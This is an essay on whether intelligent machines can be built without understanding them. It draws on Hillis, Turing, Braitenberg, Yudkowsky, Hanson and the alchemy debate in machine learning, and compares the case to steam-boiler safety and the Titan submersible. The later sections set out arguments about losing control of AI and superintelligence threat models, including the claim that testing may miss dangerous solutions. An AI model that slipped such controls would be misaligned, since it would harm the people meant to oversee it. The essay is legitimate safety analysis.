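# Whether intelligence can be built without a reductionist understanding of it

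## Hillis's argument that intelligence could be built without full analysis

Artificial intelligence researchers and philosophers have long asked whether people can build an intelligent machine before they understand intelligence. A *reductionist understanding* of a system explains what the whole does in terms of its parts and their interactions, in enough detail that someone could derive or predict its behaviour. Watchmakers understand watches this way, but nobody has such an understanding of the human brain. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the American computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988) argued that people might build a thinking machine without a reductionist understanding of it, because a little knowledge of simple rules can be enough to produce a useful system whose detailed behaviour nobody can analyse. Critics reply that people who cannot explain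 a machine will struggle to make it work, and will have no way to control it if they succeed.

### Emergence, reduction and kinds of understanding

Reduction here means a way of explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* uses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's example of headaches, which physiologists have explained once they know the detailed physical and chemical conditions under which headaches occur. People also use "reductionism" for a view about what exists (a headache is nothing over and above those conditions) and for advice about method (study the small parts first). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) lists all three kinds of claim, calling them epistemological, ontological and methodological. Hillis accepts the ontological claim, since he takes thought to have entirely physical causes, but he asks whether someone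 building an intelligence has to be able to trace those causes.

Hillis's first example of emergence is a snowflake. Its shapes repeat in threes and sixes at several scales, and they follow from the local rules for how water molecules interact. The same rules make water turn suddenly to steam at its boiling point and form whirlpools in a stream. The rules seem much simpler than any of these results, and someone who knew only the rules would struggle to guess the snowflake. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that follows from the local rules of a system's parts but is hard to foresee from those rules without running the system.

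The word "emergence" has a more contentious history than that definition suggests. G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, and philosophers have since used it in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* identifies two ideas common to most of them, that the whole depends on its parts and that it has features of its own. A tornado depends on the dust and debris that make it up, but people can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Some emergentists went much further. C. D. Broad held in 1925 that nobody could deduce the properties of certain wholes, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. Philosophers now call emergence "strong" if it brings fundamentally new powers into the world and "weak" if it is compatible with ordinary physics. Hillis's argument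 requires only the weak kind, as in snowflakes, which obey physical laws but are very hard to predict.

Some emergent behaviour can be analysed. Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, describes a simulation of ants on a grid. At each step, an ant moves to one of the eight neighbouring points, guided by how much scent is there, and drops a little scent. Ants with a weak response to scent wander at random, while those with a very strong response clump together and stop. In between, the ants form long trails, although no rule specifies trails, and a mathematical stability analysis predicts where the trails begin. Emergent behaviour can therefore surprise people at first and be explained by theory later. How often this happens, and whether it happens early enough to help a builder, varies greatly between systems.

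"Understanding" also needs to be divided into three kinds. *Process understanding* is knowledge of the procedure that produces a system. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of which parts of the finished system produce its behaviour, and how. *Behavioural knowledge* is knowledge of what the system does, but not why, under conditions somebody has tried. For thousands of years, brewers had a reliable procedure and long experience of how beer turns out, but did not know that yeast was alive.

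Philosophers disagree about whether people like those brewers understand brewing. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* separates explanatory understanding, which is roughly the grasp of a correct explanation, from pragmatic understanding, which is closer to being able to do something. Stuart adds that ability alone is not enough. Being able to see what is in front of one's eyes is not understanding, but a radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays does understand something, even if she cannot explain her method. By that standard, a good brewer understands brewing. When Hillis writes of building without understanding, he means without explanatory understanding, and he never suggests that an unskilled builder would make any progress.

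### The steps of Hillis's argument

Hillis had designed the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 processors, and he was writing for an issue of the journal *Dædalus* devoted to artificial intelligence. Interest in simulated neural networks had revived, and machines like his had made it practical to experiment with large emergent systems. He begins by examining the idea of emergence critically, even though he had reason to promote it.

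If thought emerged from neurons as snowflakes emerge from water, someone could wire together a big enough network of artificial neurons and wait for it to start thinking. Hillis calls this "a seductive idea" because it would allow people to build intelligence without the long work of understanding it, but he rejects it as a plan. The concept alone offers no guidance on how to construct the network and no insight into why it would work. He also thinks some people like emergence as "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", because it lets them believe in physical causes without accepting that the mind can be explained.

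So he asks something more practical: what is the minimum that a builder would have to know?

Hillis first estimates the size of intelligence in bits of acquired knowledge. The number of synapses in the brain, perhaps a quadrillion, gives an upper bound, because much of that capacity may be unused. Sampling what people know gives a lower bound. Skilled players of twenty questions need nearly all of their twenty yes-or-no answers, which suggests that the two players have about a million possible objects in common (two to the twentieth power). A third estimate uses the speed of learning. Experiments on memorising random syllables suggest that the maximum rate is well below 100 bits a second. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know less than 50 billion bits at the age of twenty, and real people probably average far less. Hillis settles on a billion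 bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. Large language models have since made it possible to check this figure. The estimate pleased him as an engineer, but as a human being he found it distressing that a lifetime of memories might fit on a reel of magnetic tape.

Hillis also estimates how fast the machine must read its own memory. He guesses that a mind consults large fractions of what it knows several times a second. Allowing for storage that is only ten per cent efficient, he arrives at about 100 billion bits a second. Conventional computers in 1988 reached at most a thousandth of that rate. The Connection Machine could reach it, which he concedes is "not entirely coincidence".

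Hillis is less sure whether thought depends on eyes and hands. Apes have complicated machinery for sensing and moving, and thought may depend on some of it even in people who seem to manage without it. A blind person, for example, may still use the visual parts of the brain to reason about space. Studies of patients with local brain damage could show which functions thought doesn't need. Hillis suspects that researchers overrate the senses because nearly all they know about nervous systems comes from the parts closest to input and output. He thinks the crude sensors and motors of his day might well be enough for an intelligent machine.

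These are questions of scale, but Hillis writes that the key question is one of understanding. He expects that builders would need to understand at least some of the principles behind an emergent system, even if they never learned the details. They could look for those principles by experimenting on artificial systems such as neural networks and cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update by local rules), by studying brains and evolution, or by working on theory. He then writes that one cannot conclude "that a reductionist understanding is necessary for the creation of intelligence", which sounds less moderate on its own than it does after these qualifications.

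Hillis's argument rests mainly on two examples of people achieving a lot with a small amount of understanding. Physicists had reproduced whirlpools and turbulence using simplified particles that behave very differently from real molecules. Hillis had used simulated evolution to produce efficient sorting programs that he could not explain in detail.

Hillis claims only that nobody has shown that building intelligence requires understanding it, and he points to cases in which people produced organised behaviour without a full analysis. A sceptic would dispute that intelligence belongs in the same class as whirlpools and sorting, and Hillis himself supplies part of the sceptic's case. He writes that the physicists behind the fluid model "knew a lot about fluids", and they used that knowledge to decide which features of a real fluid to keep and which to drop. A builder of minds would likewise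 need some idea of which features of a brain matter. Success was also easy to check in both examples. Anyone can compare a simulated whirlpool with a real one, or check that a list of numbers is in order, so the builders could recognise success without knowing how they had achieved it. Nobody in 1988 had an equally good test for intelligence.

Hillis ends with a guess that gives the argument some support. He doubts that the emergent system would be intelligent by itself, and suggests it would be a substrate in which intelligence could grow. He illustrates this with a parable, which he asks readers to take as a story and not a theory. About two and a half million years ago, apes imitated one another's sounds. Catchy sequences, which he calls songs, spread, recombined and competed for apes to sing them. At first the songs were parasites. Then some became attached to particular moods or activities,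 so an ape who listened could learn that another had found food or was about to attack, and apes with a better memory for songs gained an advantage. In the story, human intelligence is a partnership between the songs, which became knowledge and ways of thinking, and the apes, whose brains became big enough to hold them.

An artificial emergent system would take the place of the ape. People would have to give it human knowledge, which Hillis compares to teaching a child. He calls the process "tricky and uncertain" because such a mind would presumably absorb bad ideas as readily as good ones. The guess makes his case easier to believe because undirected interaction among simple parts would only have to produce a system that can learn logic and knowledge of the world from people. Even so, Hillis admits that hope motivates him more than the probability of success.

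### Turing's teacher and Braitenberg's vehicles

The idea of a machine that people teach was by then nearly forty years old. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being under questioning, and then asked how anyone would program a machine to play it. He wrote that he would be surprised if it took more than a billion binary digits of storage, the same figure that Hillis reached. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

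Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind. He proposed that programmers write a child's mind, with little mechanism and a lot of blank storage, and then educate it. They would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict to some extent what the pupil will do. In ordinary computing, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing's teacher therefore understands the teaching process and some of the machine's behaviour, but very little of its mechanism. Turing still thought that knowledge of the mechanism could help the experimenter. Someone who can trace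 the cause of a weakness, he remarked, can probably think of a change that will improve it, and this is one of his reasons for expecting the method to be faster than natural evolution. He also accepted that what a machine has learned will never give complete certainty of result.

Turing and Hillis both expected builders to end up with machines they could not fully follow. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a reason why this should be common. In *Vehicles* (1984), he imagined a series of carts, beginning with one whose single sensor drives a single motor. *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi's review of the book, recounts how a cart's movements start to look like fear, aggression or love when it has two sensors and two motors, with some wires crossed and some signals inhibiting instead of exciting. Such a cart is easy to invent, but a stranger who saw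 only its movements would have trouble working out the wiring.

Braitenberg named this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention, and he gave two reasons for it. The first is that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so nobody can tell which one is at work without looking inside. The second is that analysis is a kind of induction, which requires a search, while invention resembles deduction and follows a straight path. Chialvo quotes his conclusion that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) reports that the philosopher Jeff Yoshimi and the researcher Scott Hotton spent ten years on a book about the carts.

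In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, the biologists Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009) used a cart of this kind to show how analysis can go wrong. They connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic eyes to a culture of living cortical neurons. A program used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to determine which eye had the nearer obstacle, and steered the robot accordingly. The robot avoided the obstacles throughout a 1,500-second run. The biologists then imagined a colleague who did not know about the firing order and suspected that the overall rate of firing indicated which eye had the nearer obstacle. They trained a statistical classifier on firing rates alone, with no record of which neuron had fired. It identified the correct eye 90 per cent of the time on data not used in training.

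The biologists observe that most physiologists would be content with that account, but it is wrong about how the robot steered. The firing rates did carry information about the eyes, but the steering program did not use it. The colleague had every recording he could want, yet his account described the wrong mechanism, even though it predicted well. This is a stronger point than Braitenberg's because the colleague could look inside the robot.

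It also comes closer to Hillis's situation. Braitenberg's law compares an inventor with an outsider, but Hillis was not an outsider to his sorting programs. He could see every comparison they made and still could not say in detail how they worked, because he had invented only the process that found them. Chialvo similarly observes that the brain has so many interacting parts that nobody could invent its structure, which has to organise itself.

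Something similar had already happened with a much simpler machine, the Homeostat, which W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, built in 1948. It kept changing its internal state until it settled into balance with its surroundings. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* attributes both its success and the difficulty of understanding it to its very large number of possible internal states. Another cyberneticist, William Grey Walter, remarked that an experimenter could not tell what the machine's circuit was at any given moment without "killing" it and dissecting it. Giambattista Vico had argued in the eighteenth century that people can understand only what they have made, but making the Homeostat did not guarantee that Ashby could understand it.

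### Construction and control

The dispute over Hillis's argument mixes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that people can build intelligence without a reductionist understanding of it. The other is that without such an understanding, they cannot reliably predict, correct or trust what they build.

The two positions could both be true, even though they sound opposed. Brewers before Pasteur were in that situation on a small scale. They could make beer, and when a batch went sour they could throw it out and scrub the vat, without knowing what they were removing.

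Hillis argues that intelligence could be built without full analysis, but he makes only passing remarks about controlling it, and they tend to favour his critics. He writes that if the evolutionary run had failed to produce working programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. Turing was somewhat more hopeful, since the teacher he describes can partly predict the pupil and can sometimes find the cause of a fault. His account allows for partial control, in which builders combine experience of the system's behaviour with whatever they can learn about its mechanism. The word "reliably" in the control claim excludes this partial control, and how much reliability people should demand depends on what the machine can do if it goes wrong.

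Opponents are divided in the same way. Some deny that building without understanding is possible at all. In synthetic biology, *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness* states the maxim "what we do not understand we cannot build", but applies it with confidence only to one class of chemical patterns that biologists hope to engineer in living cells. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that appealing to emergence explains nothing. Others accept that builders may succeed but worry about the consequences.

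Eight cases test the two claims, from simulated fluids and evolved circuits to large language models and proposals to require proof of safety. For each, it matters what the builders did and did not understand, how they knew the result worked, and how it failed. A single clear success without a mechanistic account would go far towards settling the construction claim. The control claim is harder to test because it concerns how a system behaves in conditions that nobody tried, which good behaviour in every trial does not establish.

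## The objection that builders must understand what they build

Yudkowsky published two objections to projects like Hillis's, a year apart. He first argued that calling intelligence emergent does not explain it, which matters for building intelligence only if builders need an explanation. He then argued that people who build a mind without understanding it have no reason to expect it to turn out well. This second argument, about control, became the centre of his case.

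### What the word "emergent" tells a builder

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky compares emergence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released, and to vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force. Both ideas felt like explanations but did not help people predict anything. He thinks "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" has the same defect, because believing it does not change how anyone expects a real mind to behave. He adds that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour arising from many low-level elements, covers everything bigger than a quark.

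He accepts the verb "emerges." Saying that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms is informative because quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail. He objects when a speaker offers the noun "emergence" in place of such a model.

Yudkowsky tests the word "emergent" by deleting it and seeing what is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and he thinks the two sentences convey the same knowledge. He also suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical", which in his view leaves the sentence consistent with exactly the same outcomes.

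In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, LessWrong contributor DragonGod tried the test on a different word, "recursive". Quicksort is a recursive algorithm, meaning that it sorts a list by splitting it and then applying itself to the pieces. Without the word, "Quicksort is an algorithm" is still true, but the reader has lost a fact. Someone searching all possible programs for quicksort could use that fact to skip every program that never calls itself. DragonGod thinks "emergent" narrows a search in the same way. To call consciousness emergent is to deny that single neurons are even slightly conscious, so finding a conscious neuron would disprove the claim. Mass is not emergent in this sense, since every part of a brain has some.

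One commenter replied that, under the definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of the brain, because no neuron weighs that much. A defender can exclude such trivial cases by requiring the new property to be of a different kind from those of the parts, but "different kind" is as vague as "emergent". Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 answer to such defences, that people keep telling him "emergent" has a useful meaning but the meaning is different every time.

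DragonGod seems right that the word "emergence" can exclude some explanations, so Yudkowsky's claim that it yields no new predictions doesn't hold for every use of the word. Under the definition that fits Hillis's snowflakes, a builder should expect to learn how an emergent system behaves by running it, since calculation is unlikely to predict this in advance.

The builder still does not know which rules to run. DragonGod concedes this, noting that someone who knows only that quicksort is recursive cannot write it. Hillis made the same concession about emergence in 1988. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works well against a plan that Hillis had already rejected, but not against his actual proposal, which was to learn a few principles and discover the rest by experiment.

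### Five ways to avoid understanding intelligence

Yudkowsky turned from discussing the explanation to discussing the builders in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which he posted on 7 December 2008 during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the essay and their exchange beneath it.

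In the conversation that opens the essay, a man without technical training tells Yudkowsky that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it cannot be what makes the network work. He is right, but the man could have made a better argument, which is that a method that works whether or not its user understands it saves the user a lot of work. If intelligence is very hard to understand, whether anyone builds it at all could depend on having such a method.

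Yudkowsky then lists five proposals that he had heard for building AI:

- Buy a computer that performs as many operations a second as the human brain, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait until the Internet is so big and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
- Scan the brain precisely enough to duplicate it part by part.
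- Evolve an intelligence, using a really huge amount of computing power.

He writes that all five are ways for people to convince themselves that they can build an AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works, but adds that this belief is "not necessarily false". He thinks copying the brain and rerunning evolution will both work eventually, given enough time and resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. Nobody has yet copied a human brain. But neither method requires an account of how the parts of a brain produce thought, so Yudkowsky had accepted the construction claim in principle by 2008.

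Yudkowsky argues that proposals to build intelligence without understanding it encourage bad habits of mind. People imagine that enough brute force will solve the problem, like an acquaintance of his who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as somebody spent the money. They also mistake their own ignorance for knowledge that intelligence cannot be understood. He compares them to alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier, and they had a better idea of what they could not do.

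The comparison is fair about the disadvantage of ignorance, but it was a poor guide to which shortcut would work. The large language models of the 2020s most resemble the first proposal on Yudkowsky's list, which his concession did not cover. Their developers ran their best neural network methods on very large computers. The models also took in an enormous amount of human knowledge, as in the common-sense proposal, but from ordinary text instead of facts that programmers entered one at a time.

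His remaining argument applies whichever method succeeds. Even if someone built an AI without understanding it, he tells the man in the conversation, they could not predict "any kind of positive outcome" from it, and for all they knew it would slaughter orphans.

How well this holds up depends on the method. An accurate duplicate of someone's brain should behave much like that person, so anyone who knew the person could make some predictions. Yudkowsky warns in the same essay against drawing hope from similarity to humans, but his warning is much weaker when the similarity extends to every working part. Prediction is harder with evolution, because selecting creatures for one result, survival or a score, does not show what else they will do. "Any kind" also excludes predictions based on experience, yet Turing's teacher could predict some of the pupil's behaviour from earlier lessons. Yudkowsky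 needs the further claim that such experience stops being a good guide when the machine becomes much more capable, and he does not argue for it in the 2008 essay.

### Insight or a mass of details

Hanson commented under the essay that people should not underrate insight, but should not overrate it either, because "some systems can just be a mass of details". Anyone who wants to master such a system has to master the details. He wrote that those who count on future insights should ask how often insights occur and how many AI would need, and he did not find the track record encouraging.

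In another post the same day, he illustrated this with a calculation. If researchers found twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, the system would become two to the twentieth power, or about a million, times more effective. He thought this was still nowhere near enough for one AI project to race ahead of the whole world. In AI research he had seen endless variations on a few old architectures and very little "content", meaning the many small, separable things that a system knows. Cells, ecosystems and developed economies all need good structure, but also a lot of good content.

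Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had confused whether compact insights exist with whether some group is likely to find them in a reasonable time. This is a good distinction, but if the key insight will take researchers another century to find, somebody who wants to build an AI now is no better off than if intelligence really were a mass of details.

Hanson's comment also supports Hillis less than it first appears to. If mastering the system means mastering the details, somebody or something has to master them. Hillis wanted simulated evolution to find the details, or people to teach the machine, so that the builder wouldn't need to know them. Hanson doubted at least one version of that plan. In the same debate, he called it "pure fantasy" to think that people could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought they would need a way to inherit large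 parts of what humanity already knows, and he expected that to come from communities of developers who shared standards and slowly accumulated content.

Hanson was right about how much content a capable system would need, but training on human writing turned out to be another way to inherit it. The developers of language models did not have to master that content, or even read most of it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to the disagreement in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that intelligence must have some general principles because the same kind of brain that evolved to chip handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors. Bees, whose brains are specialised for hives, cannot build dams. If human intelligence consisted of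 a separate trick for every task, people would have had to grow a brain area for nuclear reactors before they could build one.

This is good evidence that people use common machinery for many tasks, but weaker evidence that this machinery explains what a particular mind will do. A learning procedure can be short and general while what it learns is a mass of details, in which case both men were right about different parts of the system. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this, since they think a language model may have no short and complete description because the machinery behind one behaviour could lie in a thousand different places.

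They compare the situation with a log fire. Chemists know what fire is and how to start and use it, but nobody can look at a log and predict which fragment will become the first ember to float off. For most purposes the general theory is enough, and people can put a screen in front of the embers. It would be enough for an artificial mind only if the dangerous behaviour follows from the general principles, and Hanson's comment is a reason to worry that it could follow from the details instead.

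### Anderson's case against reduction

The AI researcher Monica Anderson takes a stronger position than Hillis, who denied that anyone had shown a reductionist understanding to be necessary. She thinks reductionist methods are unsuited to building intelligence and have held the field back.

Anderson takes intelligence to be the ability to solve problems in their contexts. She argues that programmers instead discard context and break complex problems into simple subproblems, so that they can reuse the solutions elsewhere. In her view, the most reductionist researchers in the world therefore spent the twentieth century working on one of its most holistic phenomena. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017) lists what she believes reductionist methods demand: the best possible answer, every possible answer, the same result each time, a result within a fixed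 time, the simplest theory that fits the data, and an understanding of how the result came about. Human judgement meets few of these demands, and Anderson wants AI researchers to pursue a "model-free" approach that gives them up. She adds in *Experimental Epistemology* that science has no equations or other models for how understanding, learning or creativity work, although theories about them must be detailed enough to program.

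A programmer who writes the blog *weird things* quoted Anderson's argument at length in *the amazing intuitive, understanding a.i.?* and rejected it. Programmers cannot ignore context, he writes, because it determines what a program should do next. Before he stores a company's customer records, he has to ask who will use them and for what. He also thinks Anderson is attacking an approach that was abandoned decades ago. Neural network researchers had long been reducing brain cells to their simplest abstractions and studying what emerged from their interactions. This reductionist method was producing the emergent behaviour Anderson wanted, although she had said it could not.

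The history supports him more than it supports Anderson. But taking a brain apart to find components for a network is different from explaining what the finished network does, and Anderson has a point about the explaining. Developers of large neural networks stopped demanding to understand how each answer came about, and their systems improved enormously. They did not give up everything on her list, since training is a search for the best score on some measure. And the lack of equations for understanding may only mean that scientists haven't found them yet, as in Yudkowsky's remark about ignorance.

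Anderson is least convincing on control. In *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023), an interview for the podcast *The Futurists*, she said that AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended, is trivial, and that malevolent behaviour must be programmed intentionally. This fits badly with the rest of her view, because if an intelligent system gets its useful behaviour without a programmer specifying it, it could presumably get harmful behaviour the same way.

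### Alchemy and the steam engine

By 2017 the argument had reached the people building the networks. At NIPS, the main machine learning conference of the time, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a paper he and Ben Recht had written ten years earlier. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, according to Synced (2017). The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that researchers understood very poorly.

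Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that engineering has nearly always come before theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He says this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance, so somebody has to build the thing first.

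LeCun's best evidence comes from his own field. He writes that researchers once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a solution, even though in practice it did. They worked instead on methods they could prove theorems about, which he compares to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that they are somewhere else. This is a strong argument against requiring a theory before building, because here the requirement delayed a method that worked.

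The airplane is a less clear example. In 2008 Yudkowsky used flight to argue that builders do need understanding, because someone who knows only that birds fly will struggle to build a flying machine without the concept of lift. The Wright brothers had more than trial and error but much less than a theory. They understood the concept of lift and measured it on small model wings in a wind tunnel before they flew, but theorists worked out how to calculate it for a real wing only years later.

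LeCun called understanding a good thing, pointed to workshops he had organised to bring in mathematicians, and told Rahimi to help develop the missing theory. But he wrote that criticising the field for its lack of theory is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", two physicists who helped to found thermodynamics after Watt had built his engines.

"High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a 1992 paper by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, supports LeCun about the order of events (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). But Leveson describes Watt as unique among the early inventors of steam engines in his contact with scientists who studied heat. He was friendly with Joseph Black, the chemist who discovered latent heat (the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter). Watt did not have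 Carnot's theory of heat engines, but he knew more of the relevant science than his competitors did, and he built a better engine.

Watt also refused to build high-pressure engines. They would have given more power for less money, but he thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable. The engines he made with his partner Matthew Boulton ran at a low pressure of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon produced high-pressure engines.

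Early steamboat engines worked, but their boilers sometimes exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Engineers had quickly learned a lot about how steam behaves in a cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion weakens it or why it bursts. They fitted safety valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs to melt if the boiler got too hot, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on the engineers' ignorance of what went on inside the boiler, and partly on their assumption that operators would be competent and careful. In practice, operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

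She concludes that rudimentary knowledge was enough to build and use low-pressure engines, but that "safe high-pressure engines required a deeper scientific foundation". LeCun's precedent therefore supports the construction claim about AI and, for several decades, the control claim as well.

The later history suggests that full understanding was not needed to make boilers safer. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years on boiler experiments, partly with federal funding, and disproved several popular theories of explosions. Congress finally passed an effective steamboat law in 1852, and accidents fell. Yet by Leveson's account, engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the century. They had learned enough about boiler failures from the experiments to write useful rules without a full theory.

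The theory also did not prevent deaths where nobody enforced the rules. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, whose population was only about twice as large. Engineers in both countries had access to the same physics, but Britain had fewer deaths because it had imposed high standards on the makers and users of boilers. The United States caught up through insurance companies, associations for preventing explosions and the uniform boiler codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

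Leveson also concluded that software for dangerous systems should be kept simple enough to check. Ontario Hydro had recently obtained a licence for a computerised system to shut down a nuclear power plant. The system had about 6,000 lines of plain code, and engineers were able to verify it as well as test it. The equivalent system for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and was too complex to verify with the methods of the day. The simple design is clearly better for a shutdown system, but a simple design may not be possible for an intelligent machine if Hanson is right that such a machine needs a mass of details.

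### Where the objection stood by 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares agreed with Rahimi's comparison to alchemy, and titled their book's chapter on AI companies' attempts to align their systems "An Alchemy, Not a Science". But they no longer used the comparison to argue that the alchemists would fail to build anything. In the book's supplement, they write that the idea that people must understand intelligence in order to produce it "doesn't hold water", and they think this applies to superhuman AI too. They point out that developers have got a long way with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers during training, which doesn't require them to understand intelligence. They also note that natural selection produced human beings without any understanding.

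MIRI had moved towards this position earlier. In *MIRI's Approach*, the institute granted that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far with no formal understanding of probability. It also called extensive testing essential for a machine smarter than people, but not sufficient, because such a machine might find a bad solution that no tester had anticipated. To be confident that it would not, its builders would need to know how it searches for solutions and why the search should produce only satisfactory ones.

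In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people keep making smarter machines that they do not control, and that a sufficiently smart one would kill everyone. They attribute the danger entirely to this lack of control. They point out that their argument doesn't depend on whether intelligence is understandable, since a machine no human could ever understand might be just as deadly. Understanding matters to them mainly because it would let people build such machines safely after halting the present race.

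In effect, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* replies to the boiler precedent that the engineers could learn from the wreckage. It accepts that engineering usually matures through trial and error, but argues that humanity would not survive the first serious error with a superintelligence. It also questions whether warning signs would help, citing *Titan*, a submersible that carried paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges and told critics that these would reveal any weakness in time. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in hull strain. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

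The gauges failed for much the same reason as the lead plugs on the steamboats: the people relying on them did not know enough about what they were protecting. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI. It considers the view that a deeper understanding of how networks generalise from their training data may be unnecessary for alignment, or out of reach. It concludes that a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be safe enough, as with earlier powerful and dangerous technologies. The history of boilers partly supports this. Shallow knowledge was enough to make boilers reasonably safe once people studied failures carefully and enforced rules, but thousands had died by then.

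In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that repeated cycles of pressure could damage *Titan*'s hull, and that monitoring was not enough when a hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. Like the American boiler owners of 1905, the company could have used knowledge that already existed. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position, because nobody has a theory of AI good enough to give them a warning as specific as Lochridge's. They write that if a superintelligence destroyed humanity and the experts could somehow go back and study the disaster, the experts still would not know what the machine had been thinking.

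## Fluid flow reproduced with simplified particles

Physicists have had good equations for moving fluids, the Navier-Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century, but can solve them exactly in only a few simple cases. The equations relate a fluid's changing velocity to its pressure, its viscosity (internal friction) and its convection (the way a moving fluid carries its own momentum with it). To predict how air will flow around a wing, engineers usually divide space into small cells and have a computer approximate the solution.

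In the 1980s physicists reproduced fluid flow by simulating a crowd of very crude particles, without writing the equations of fluid flow into the program. Hillis used this model as his first example. People could run it without solving the equations, but its inventors needed to know more than the two conservation laws he mentions.

### Particles hopping on a grid

The model, a lattice gas, is a kind of cellular automaton. Its particles sit on the points of a flat grid, where every point has six neighbours. All the particles have the same mass and speed, and each one faces a neighbouring point. No two particles at the same point can face the same way, so a computer needs only six bits to store each point, one for each direction.

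At each tick of the clock, every particle hops one link in the direction it faces. Particles that have arrived at the same point then collide by fixed rules. In the simplest version, two particles that meet head-on both turn through 60 degrees, and three that come in from evenly spaced directions go back the way they came. All the others carry straight on. These collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum. (Momentum is mass times velocity, and opposite momenta cancel, so a head-on pair has a total of zero both before and after.)

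A few grid points on their own show only flickering arrows. The fluid appears in averages over many points, where the number of particles gives the density and their average velocity gives the flow. To make a current, programmers feed in particles at one edge and remove them at the other. Whirlpools form behind a flat plate placed in the current, as Rothman and Zaleski (1994) illustrate in *Lattice-gas models of phase separation* with one of the earliest simulations. According to Hasslacher's *Discrete Fluids* (1987), the essential part of such a program took a few dozen lines of Fortran, compared with several hundred for an ordinary fluid simulation. Yepez (1999) recounts in *The Classical Lattice-Gas Method* that the physicist Stephen Wolfram ran the first flow simulations on a grid of this kind in 1985, using Hillis's Connection Machine.

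### Why crude particles can be enough

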